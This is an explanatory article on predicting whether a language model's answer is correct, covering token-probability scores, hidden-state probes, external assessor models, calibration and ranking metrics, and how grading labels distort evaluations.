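# Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct: probes and external calibrator models

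## What a correctness predictor does and how it is scored

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has little to judge them by. A correctness predictor is any system that scores an answer, ideally with the probability that it is right. The model that wrote the answer is called the target model. Predictors range from a one-line calculation on numbers the target model already computes to a second language model trained on tens of thousands of graded answers. An operator can use the score to decide which answers to show and which to pass to a person.

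*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating $P(\text{correct} \mid q, r)$, the probability that the target model's response $r$ to a question $q$ is correct. Dropping the response leaves $P(\text{correct} \mid q)$, the probability that the target model will answer the question correctly. An assessor is a separate model that estimates this from the question alone. It runs before the target model has written anything, which can save the computation spent on a bad answer, but it can only learn what sort of question the target model tends to get wrong. A predictor that also reads the response can catch a mistake in it. Both probabilities are specific to one target model, because a model with a billion parameters may fail on a question that a model with 70 billion nearly always gets right.

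### Sources of a score and the access they need

The cheapest source is the target model's own token probabilities. At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(r \mid q) = P(r_1 \mid q) \times P(r_2 \mid q, r_1) \times \cdots \times P(r_T \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{T-1})$$

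Here $r_1$ to $r_T$ are the $T$ tokens of the response. Every factor is below 1, so long answers score low whether or not they are correct. Researchers often use $P(r \mid q)^{1/T}$ to compensate. Token-probability scores need no training, but they require access to the probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't return.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes in its output, such as "80%", when asked in the prompt how sure it is. Obtaining it requires only text. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn against treating stated confidence as equivalent to token probabilities, because either can be trustworthy when the other is not.

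In *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, Ulmer (2024) trained an external calibrator model that predicts confidence using only the text of the target model's input and output. Training such a model requires answers already graded for correctness.

The remaining source is the target model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing its answer. Reading them requires the model's weights. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers, uses the usual names for these levels of access: black-box for text only, grey-box for token probabilities and white-box for the weights. Only the developer of a closed model can read its hidden states, so nearly all published evidence on hidden states comes from open models, which anyone can download. The open models studied mostly have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models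 in use are not among them.

Hidden states need a little more explanation. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of near-identical layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer then adds two updates to that vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each position on its own:

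$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The running total $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into the probabilities for the next token. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) worked with models from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. A 50-token answer from the larger model therefore produces 1,600 hidden states, one per token per layer. Researchers often read just one of them, at the answer's final token, because attention lets that position use information from all the tokens before it. A probe is a small classifier trained on such vectors.

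A model computes its token probabilities from its last hidden state, so the hidden states must hold at least as much information as the probabilities. Liang and colleagues organize their survey around this ordering, but they add that a classifier may not manage to use the information present.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the current work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and introduced two quantities that later papers still use.

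P(True) is the probability the model gives to the claim that a proposed answer is true. The method samples an answer from the model, puts it in a new prompt as the "proposed answer", offers the options (A) True and (B) False, and records the probability of "(A)". This requires no training. With no examples in the prompt, the scores were badly calibrated and clustered near 50%. Adding twenty worked examples improved the scores, and for short answers it also helped to show the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them.

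P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a trained prediction of whether the model will answer a question correctly, made without seeing a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "know" and 10 labeled "don't know" in the training set. They then added a small output head to the model, trained both together on these labels, and read the prediction at the question's last token. The target is a success rate, which can be high even when the model lacks knowledge. For example, a model that picks integers at random will succeed about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. Kadavath and colleagues also pointed out that the head might be learning only how hard questions are in general, rather than anything specific to the model.

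The P(True) and P(IK) results are dated because the models are more than four years old. But P(True) is still a standard baseline, and Xiao and colleagues describe their question-only predictor as a more general version of P(IK).

### Ranking, calibration and selective answering

Accuracy, the share of answers a predictor judges correctly, is a poor measure when the target model is usually right. Google's Gemma3-27B correctly answers 78.8% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, so a predictor that labels every answer "right" is 78.8% accurate. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, P(True) reached 78.9% on that model. Researchers therefore measure other properties, and a small invented example shows how a predictor can do well on one and badly on another.

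Suppose a language model gives 100 answers, and 69 are right. A predictor gives 60 of the answers a score of 0.9 each, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.6 each, and 24 of those are right.

Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a study of systems built from several language models, gives a formula that includes this rule for ties. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs. The right answer scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6 in 720 pairs, the reverse is true in 360, and the other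 1,059 are ties. AUROC is therefore (720 + 1,059/2) / 2,139, or about 0.58. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A predictor is calibrated if, among the answers it scores at $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's size:

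$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example, 75% of the answers scored 0.9 are right, as are 60% of those scored 0.6, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The value depends on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

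The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The example comes to 0.222.

A predictor that scores every answer 0.69 has an ECE of 0, because 69% of the answers are right, and an AUROC of 0.5, because it cannot tell any answer from any other. A perfectly calibrated predictor may therefore provide no information about which answers are right. The constant predictor's Brier score is 0.214, which is lower, and so better, than the original predictor's. The original separates the answers a little, but its overconfidence at 0.9 raises its Brier score more than the separation lowers it. Recalibrating it by moving the 0.9 down to 0.75 removes that penalty and leaves the ranking unchanged.

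| | Scores 0.9 and 0.6 | Constant 0.69 | Scores 0.75 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.214 | 0.209 |
| Prediction-rejection ratio | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own, and *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports it next to a constant-prediction baseline. A predictor can also rank questions well but assign them inaccurate probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data raised AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. Most of the improvement seems to have been in the probabilities, since the ranking was already good.

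The last row of the table is for selective answering, where the system withholds the answers with the lowest scores. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and risk is the error rate among those. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the score threshold changes. In the example, answering only the 60 high-scored questions gives 60% coverage at 25% risk, while answering every question gives 31% risk.

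The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) condenses this kind of curve into one number by comparing it with two extremes. Rejecting answers at random leaves the risk where it was. An oracle would reject every wrong answer first. With $A$ as the area under the curve of accuracy among the retained answers against the share rejected,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{predictor}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

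*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) interprets a score of 1 as matching the oracle, 0 as matching random rejection, and a negative score as worse than random. The example predictor scores about 0.18, which is less than a fifth of the oracle's gain over random rejection.

PRR and AUROC both depend only on how the scores order the answers, but they can rank methods differently. AUROC counts every pair of answers equally, while PRR gives more weight to errors among the highest-scored answers because those answers are kept at every threshold. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), a variant of a token-probability score beat the original on PRR in all ten data splits, while the AUROC differences were small and favored neither score consistently. The paper's PRR figures cover only the first 30% or 50% of rejections, so they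 apply to a system that still answers at least half of its questions.

Of the 146 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues that aim to predict correctness, 81 report only ranking measures. These measures can show that one score orders answers better than another, but not whether answers scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public documentation for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

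### Where the labels come from

Training a predictor and computing any of these measures both require a right-or-wrong label for each answer. When the answer is an option letter or a number, a program can compare it with the key, which takes little compute and is mostly reliable. However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that the program marks a response wrong if it cannot match it to any option, so the labels partly measure length if those responses tend to be long.

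Free-form answers are harder to label as right or wrong. For years researchers used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted an answer as right if it scored above a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) compared these labels with human judgment on 200 answers from Mistral-7B, an open model. People agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" labels. The sample deliberately included extra cases where ROUGE and a judging model disagreed, so it makes ROUGE look less accurate than it usually is. The effect of the labels on a predictor's measured performance can still be large. On Mistral-7B's answers to a set of search questions, one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions, the AUROC only fell from 0.709 to 0.700.

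*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) explains how a grader's mistakes can distort AUROC. If the mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's scores, AUROC drifts towards 0.5 and no method gains an unfair advantage. If the mistakes and the scores share a cause, AUROC is inflated because the predictor's scores partly predict the grader's mistakes. The paper demonstrates this with answer length. A long answer gets a low sequence probability, and ROUGE-L also tends to mark it wrong, so a long correct answer can count as an error the predictor caught. In the paper's experiments, an answer's token count was competitive with serious methods when overlap metrics supplied the labels, but ranked last when models judged the answers.

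A trained predictor is more exposed to grading errors than a fixed formula, because it learns whatever separates the two labels, including the grader's mistakes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists answer length and phrasing among the surface cues that correlate with correctness labels and that a probe can learn instead of correctness. Srey and colleagues trained probes on Qwen-3-8B with labels from ROUGE, from a specialised consistency model and from a judging model. The judge's labels gave the highest AUROC, but some of that advantage may be circular, since the same judge was their default source of true labels.

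Judging models are now the usual choice, and their mistakes also run in one direction. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 900 answers from three open models that a person had also checked. When asked whether the reference answer supported everything in the response, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the person had accepted, typically because a correct answer added true details missing from the short reference. Its wrongful rejections fell to 40 under a second prompt, which asked for factual correctness and told the judge not to penalize additions. Claude Opus 4.7 made only 28 such errors under the first prompt, so using a strong judge is not enough to prevent them. A predictor trained on GPT-5.4's labels under the first prompt would largely learn to detect whether an answer elaborates.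 The answers all came from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and error rates may differ for larger ones, but fuller answers contain more details that this kind of grader can reject.

These comparisons use human labels as the reference, but those labels are also inexact. Two annotators with the same instructions independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers. Their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best combination of judge and prompt reached a kappa of 0.78 against the first annotator's labels on one target model's answers.

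## Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states

Once the graded answers and hidden states are collected, fitting a probe takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Running the target model uses most of the compute, and several of the decisions that affect the result come before the fitting.

### Building a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *No Answer Needed* to build probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset, taking the most probable token at every step so that each question had one answer. They graded the answers against the key and saved the hidden states at the last token of each question. Because a probe needs plenty of both right and wrong answers, they looked for datasets on which the models had middling accuracy. They also avoided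 multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess would be labeled correct.

They set aside 10,000 questions for choosing which layer to read. Using three-fold cross-validation on these questions, they trained probes at every second layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones, and kept the layer with the highest average AUROC. Probes on early layers did badly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the model. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* also reports the best results near mid-depth, in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the best layer can depend on the text. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) got the best results from layer 20 of a 32-layer model on sentences mostly built from tables of facts, and from layer 28 on sentences the model had written. They had no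 explanation for the difference.

The final test has to use questions that were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer. If the data include several answers to each question, they should all go in the same set, because otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the question. *Generalizable Probes* sampled 32 answers per question and split the data by question into training, validation and test sets.

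Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of GPU time, most of it to collect hidden states. Fitting a probe to 10,000 of them took less than three minutes on a CPU.

### Fitting the weights

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression turns this sum into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \tilde h + b)}}$$

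Here $\tilde h$ is the hidden state, usually rescaled so that each dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. Fitting adjusts the weights $w$ and constant $b$ in small steps to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The other standard fit, the difference of means, needs only two averages. With $\mu_{\text{true}}$ as the average hidden state for right answers, $\mu_{\text{false}}$ as the average for wrong ones and $\mu$ as the midpoint between them,

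$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose hidden states had two dimensions and averaged (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then $w$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new answer with hidden state (3, 5) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2), so it scores (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.9. An answer with hidden state (4, 1) scores (1.5 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −0.7. A positive score means the hidden state is closer to the average for right answers than to the average for wrong ones. The score is a distance, not a probability, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues evaluate it only by AUROC.

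The difference of means doesn't account for how much each dimension varies. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 among both right and wrong answers, and the second has a standard deviation of 1. An answer at (7, 1) is much more likely to be wrong, because its second coordinate equals the wrong-answer average and is four standard deviations from the right-answer average, while its first coordinate is within two standard deviations of both. But the difference of means gives it a score of 1.1, which suggests that it is right. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this by using $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}})$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the dimensions vary. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, $w$ becomes (1/3, 4), and the same answer scores −6.5 before division by the length of $w$. Logistic regression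 can learn a similar correction from the labels.

These differences also appear in real data. On *Generalizable Probes*' validation questions for Llama-3.2-3B, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.55, logistic regression 0.62, LDA 0.66 and a small neural network 0.76. The order was the same for the other two models. On the test questions, the network beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10. Srey and colleagues found much less benefit from neural networks. On Qwen-3-8B, non-linear probes helped with weak inputs but added little when the input was the hidden state, and they generally did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar datasets.

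The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. *Generalizable Probes* trained its networks on 640,000 to 1.2 million examples per model, while Srey and colleagues had about 800 per dataset. The labels also differ. *Generalizable Probes* appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict, from the hidden state at that word, whether the word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so features of the answer alone, such as its length, cannot help the probe. However, if the hidden state held separate signals for correctness and the appended word, a small network could tell whether they matched, but a linear probe could not, because it only computes a weighted sum. These labels therefore probably make linear probes look worse than ordinary labels would.

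The scheme seems to remove some shortcuts. Compared with networks trained under it, networks trained on ordinary labels, using the hidden state at the last token of the answer, did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models but worse in five of six tests on other datasets. The two setups also use hidden states from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

### When to read the hidden states

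A probe at the last token of the question produces its score before the target model has written anything. An operator can use the score to decide whether to refuse the question, search for documents first or send the question to a stronger model. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) and the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both use this position. In the second study, some models answered "I don't know" without being told to, and these replies were strongly associated with the probe's score, so the probe seems to track something like confidence. It cannot detect a mistake the model makes later, while writing its answer. This may be one reason why the probes in that study transferred to other factual questions but not to math word problems.

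Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their working, then check it or try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers are correct. They split the working wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the answer in each piece. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of math problems and one of logic puzzles. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school math, 0.84 on competition math and 0.67 on logic puzzles. ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the models and datasets. Their search over probe settings often selected a linear probe.

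Zhang and colleagues also read the hidden states partway through each attempt at the competition problems, before the intermediate answer appeared. At the end of an attempt, the probe was 79% accurate. Its accuracy was 14% lower a tenth of the way through, 10% lower at the halfway point and 5% lower just before the end, so most of what it could detect was present early. They used this kind of score to stop the model's reasoning once an intermediate answer looked right, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing the model's accuracy.

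A probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was much worse at predicting correctness on the same competition problems than a probe on the reasoning version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal of correctness in the hidden states. But the two models also produce very different text, and long reasoning often contains explicit checks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

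A low probe score partway through a solution does not mean that the target model can repair the error. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused Qwen3 models in the middle of math problems and prompted them to write a question about their partial solution, usually for another copy of the same model to answer. The probe used the hidden states before and after the question to predict how often the solution would end correctly, and its predictions were better with both states than with either one alone. Its Brier score was 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for the 14-billion-parameter one. However, larger models make fewer errors, which lowers the Brier score even if the probe is no better. Always predicting an 85% chance of success for a model that is right 85% of the time gives a score of 0.128.

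When a step's score was low, Luo and colleagues then gave the model an answer to its question and had it rewrite the step. The rewriting made correct solutions wrong as often as it fixed incorrect ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model in its non-thinking mode, accuracy on competition math was 86.6% without the procedure and 85.6% with it, a difference within the margin of error. The score may be more useful for deciding when to stop or when to pass the problem to something else.

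Probing the hidden states after the model has answered provides the most information, and it is the natural choice for flagging or withholding answers. It saves no computation on the original answer, but a system can still discard a low-scoring answer and generate another.

### Comparing the possible inputs

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the raw hidden state, but they have often changed the labels, the prompts and the type of probe at the same time. To separate these effects, Srey and colleagues compared 19 inputs under the same conditions, using hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns and combinations of these. They tested five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets: three with short factual answers, two with yes-or-no questions and two with multiple-choice questions. They trained on 80% of the about 1,000 answers from each dataset, using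 a linear probe by default.

The table shows six of the inputs. The first two columns of figures are averages over all five models, with training and test questions from the same dataset. The last two are for Qwen-3-8B only and show AUROC when the probe was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on, with either the same format as the training dataset or a different one.

| Input to the probe | AUROC, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset | AUROC, new format |
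|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten largest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Largest token probability | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The lookback ratio measures how the model's attention divides between the prompt and the text it has already written. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two describe how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

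On familiar data, no elaborate input clearly outperformed the plain hidden state. Concatenating the hidden states of all layers gave an AUROC of 0.81, slightly worse than using the last layer alone. Using the ten largest token probabilities instead of only the largest raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.75, so much of the useful information in the probabilities lies outside the top one.

The calibration results are less encouraging, with an ECE of about 0.22. The hidden-state probe's probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, even on the kind of question it had trained on. A likely reason is that the probe has thousands of weights but only about 800 training examples, which tends to push its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The small test sets, of about 200 answers each, also inflate ECE somewhat.

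When the format changed, the hidden-state probes lost most of their advantage over chance, while internal variance kept almost all of its AUROC. With only three inputs, the probe has few ways to learn the peculiarities of one dataset. But this result is specific to Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma-3-12B, the ranking of the individual inputs changed substantially, and no single input was always best.

Training a probe takes few labels. On Qwen-3-8B, Srey and colleagues found that most of the improvement in AUROC came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers or so. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust performance from 160 labels, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. These numbers are enough only if the sample contains a reasonable number of errors. A model that is right 95% of the time makes only about six errors in 128 answers, so a probe for one of today's strongest models on routine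 questions would probably need many more labels.

Label quality also matters. Srey and colleagues prefer labels from a judging model, and a check against human grading supports this. On 100 answers to science questions, the judge agreed with a person 94% of the time and ROUGE-L only 55%. The gap was much smaller on questions about obscure subjects, at 97% against 95%, but agreement can be high there simply because most answers have the same label. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, was 0.88 for the judge and 0.76 for ROUGE-L on those questions.

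Srey and colleagues also varied the prompt on two multiple-choice datasets, asking for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning first or for step-by-step reasoning. Probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, they recovered part of the loss and occasionally did as well as or better than with direct answers. The target model's accuracy didn't fall, so the probes seem to have done worse because the hidden states were harder to read, not because the answers were worse. One hypothesis is that a short explanation adds formulaic words that carry little information about correctness, and that averaging over them dilutes the signal. Follow-up tests gave this mixed support. Reading only the answer's tokens helped some hidden-state probes but badly hurt some probes based on probabilities.

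Although reasoning can hurt, on a set of competition math problems it improved both Gemma-3-12B's accuracy and the probes' predictions of whether its answers were correct. Solutions to these problems depend largely on intermediate steps, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. For simple questions, Srey and colleagues recommend asking for the answer directly.

### Truth, or something correlated with it

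Early probes were trained for a slightly different task, distinguishing true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, about half of them false. They fed the statements to two open models with about 7 billion parameters and trained a small neural network to classify them from the hidden states at the final word. They called the method SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). To test whether the classifier generalized to new topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Prompting OPT-6.7b to judge the statements, with a few worked examples, gave about 54%.

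SAPLMA did worse on sentences OPT-6.7b had generated, which are closer to what a correctness predictor has to judge. Its accuracy on 245 of these was at most 64%, partly because it classified about 70% of them as true when fewer than half were. The probe's scores had shifted with the change in text, even though the target model was the same. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen on a separate part of the sample, increased accuracy to 71%. AUROC at the same layer was 0.76, so some of the error came from the threshold rather than the ranking.

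Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, raised a more basic objection, that the method did not generalize to negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They rebuilt it on a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its accuracy was 81% to 83% on ordinary scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% on the negated versions, well below chance. A probe whose output barely changed when "not" was added would produce this result, since it would rate the negation of a true sentence as true.

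Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. They accepted that more varied training data would probably produce better probes, but doubted that it would solve the problem in general, because a probe can always learn another accidental correlation.

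The objection is weaker for a probe that only classifies answers to one kind of question, where negation may be rare. Such a probe can be useful without detecting truth in general, as long as the correlation it relies on persists. High accuracy on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data doesn't show that the correlation will persist.

How well a probe works also depends on what the target model learned in training. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of open models. Its training data are public, so they could check which facts the data contained. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a linear probe scored 71% and 78% on two sets of questions about facts in the training data, but 51% on each of two sets about later events. A version of SAPLMA that chose among answer options scored 83% and 86% on the first two sets and 41% and 60% on the other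 two.

The way Ye and colleagues filtered the questions exaggerates the gap. To exclude events the models might have learned about anyway, they removed any question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts, which left unusually hard questions. Even so, a hidden state may hold little that separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one when the model has never encountered the fact. An operator who wants to catch wrong answers about recent events mainly needs the probe to give all such questions low scores, not to separate right answers from wrong ones among them.

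### Claims in long answers

A single score for a whole biography is of limited use if the text contains twenty true claims and two false ones. Scoring each claim separately is harder than scoring short answers, because the hidden state at the end of a claim also reflects everything before it. Azaria and Mitchell suggested subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous statement, but did not test this. Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinated entities in long answers, and *Generalizable Probes* reports that these probes transferred between target models.

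Srey and colleagues tested whether probes trained only on short benchmark answers could classify individual claims in long texts. They had three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters write long texts about 500 subjects from nine groups, including people, books and cities. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite split each text into claims, and GPT-5.4-Mini graded them. The researchers trained the probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the seven benchmarks, without using labels from the long texts.

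On Qwen-3-8B's texts, the probe on the last hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.58 over eight of the groups, not far above chance, compared with 0.68 for internal variance. A hidden-state probe trained instead on 256 claims from the ninth group, a set of biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on biographies from that group but averaged 0.62 on the other eight. The small set of labels therefore helped much more in its own domain than in others.

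The benchmark-trained probes kept some predictive signal on long texts, but they did not clearly outperform the target model's token probabilities, which require no training. Entropy alone also scored 0.68 on Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma-3-12B it scored 0.61 and internal variance scored 0.59, while both scored 0.66 on Llama-3.1-8B. Since entropy is one of the three numbers in internal variance, it may supply most of the signal that remained on long texts. The best benchmark-trained probes did about as well overall as semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of five sampled answers, but the probes needed only one answer.

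Results also varied by subject. On Qwen-3-8B, the benchmark-trained probe with the best average had an AUROC of 0.80 for claims about films and 0.62 for claims about historical and other events. These labels are less reliable than those for the benchmarks, because GPT-5.4-Mini graded eight of the nine groups without reference texts.

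## Separate models that read the question and the answer

A hospital that uses a closed model through an API can't read the model's hidden states, but it can save the questions and answers, have someone grade the answers, and train a second model on this data to predict whether a new answer is correct.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the assessor. They objected that evaluations reduce a large set of graded answers to an average, which says little about how a system will do on a new problem. An assessor uses the individual grades as training data and estimates

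$$\hat R(r \mid \pi, \mu),$$

the probability of result $r$ when a system with profile $\pi$ faces a problem $\mu$. Because the system is one of the inputs, a single assessor can cover several systems. The paper proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, used small open models to predict whether a stronger black-box model would answer a question correctly. They ran each question through a small model, took a vector representing it (an embedding), and trained a light probe on the vector to make the prediction. They tried fifteen small models, two target models and six benchmarks. Embeddings from Llama3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA but only 0.643 on MMLU.

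One likely reason for the gap is that a predictor can judge a trivia question's difficulty from the question alone, for example when it is about an obscure footballer. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so some correct answers are lucky guesses, which can't be predicted from the question. Results were also weaker on reasoning-heavy benchmarks such as SuperGPQA. A larger predictor was not reliably better; performance depended more on how well the small model's embeddings matched the strong model's pattern of successes.

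*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the embedding with ratings that a person can read. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social science. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A classic test of whether someone understands another person's false belief might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. One scale measures the volume of work, because getting ten additions all right is harder than getting one right, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth rating estimates how hard the answer is to guess.

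For each of 15 target models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) to predict success from these ratings. They compared it with a random forest trained on word embeddings and a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. On familiar tasks, the average AUROC was 0.84 for both the ratings and the fine-tuned model, and 0.81 for the embeddings. The ratings gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.04 for the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings existed, training on them took four seconds, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on one GPU.

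These figures are much higher than 0.643, but they pool 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Suppose a target model gets 95 of 100 questions right on an easy benchmark and 50 of 100 on a hard one. An assessor that gives every easy question the same high score and every hard question the same low score has an AUROC of 0.78 on the pooled questions, but only 0.5 within either benchmark. An operator whose questions are all similar can expect results closer to those from a single benchmark.

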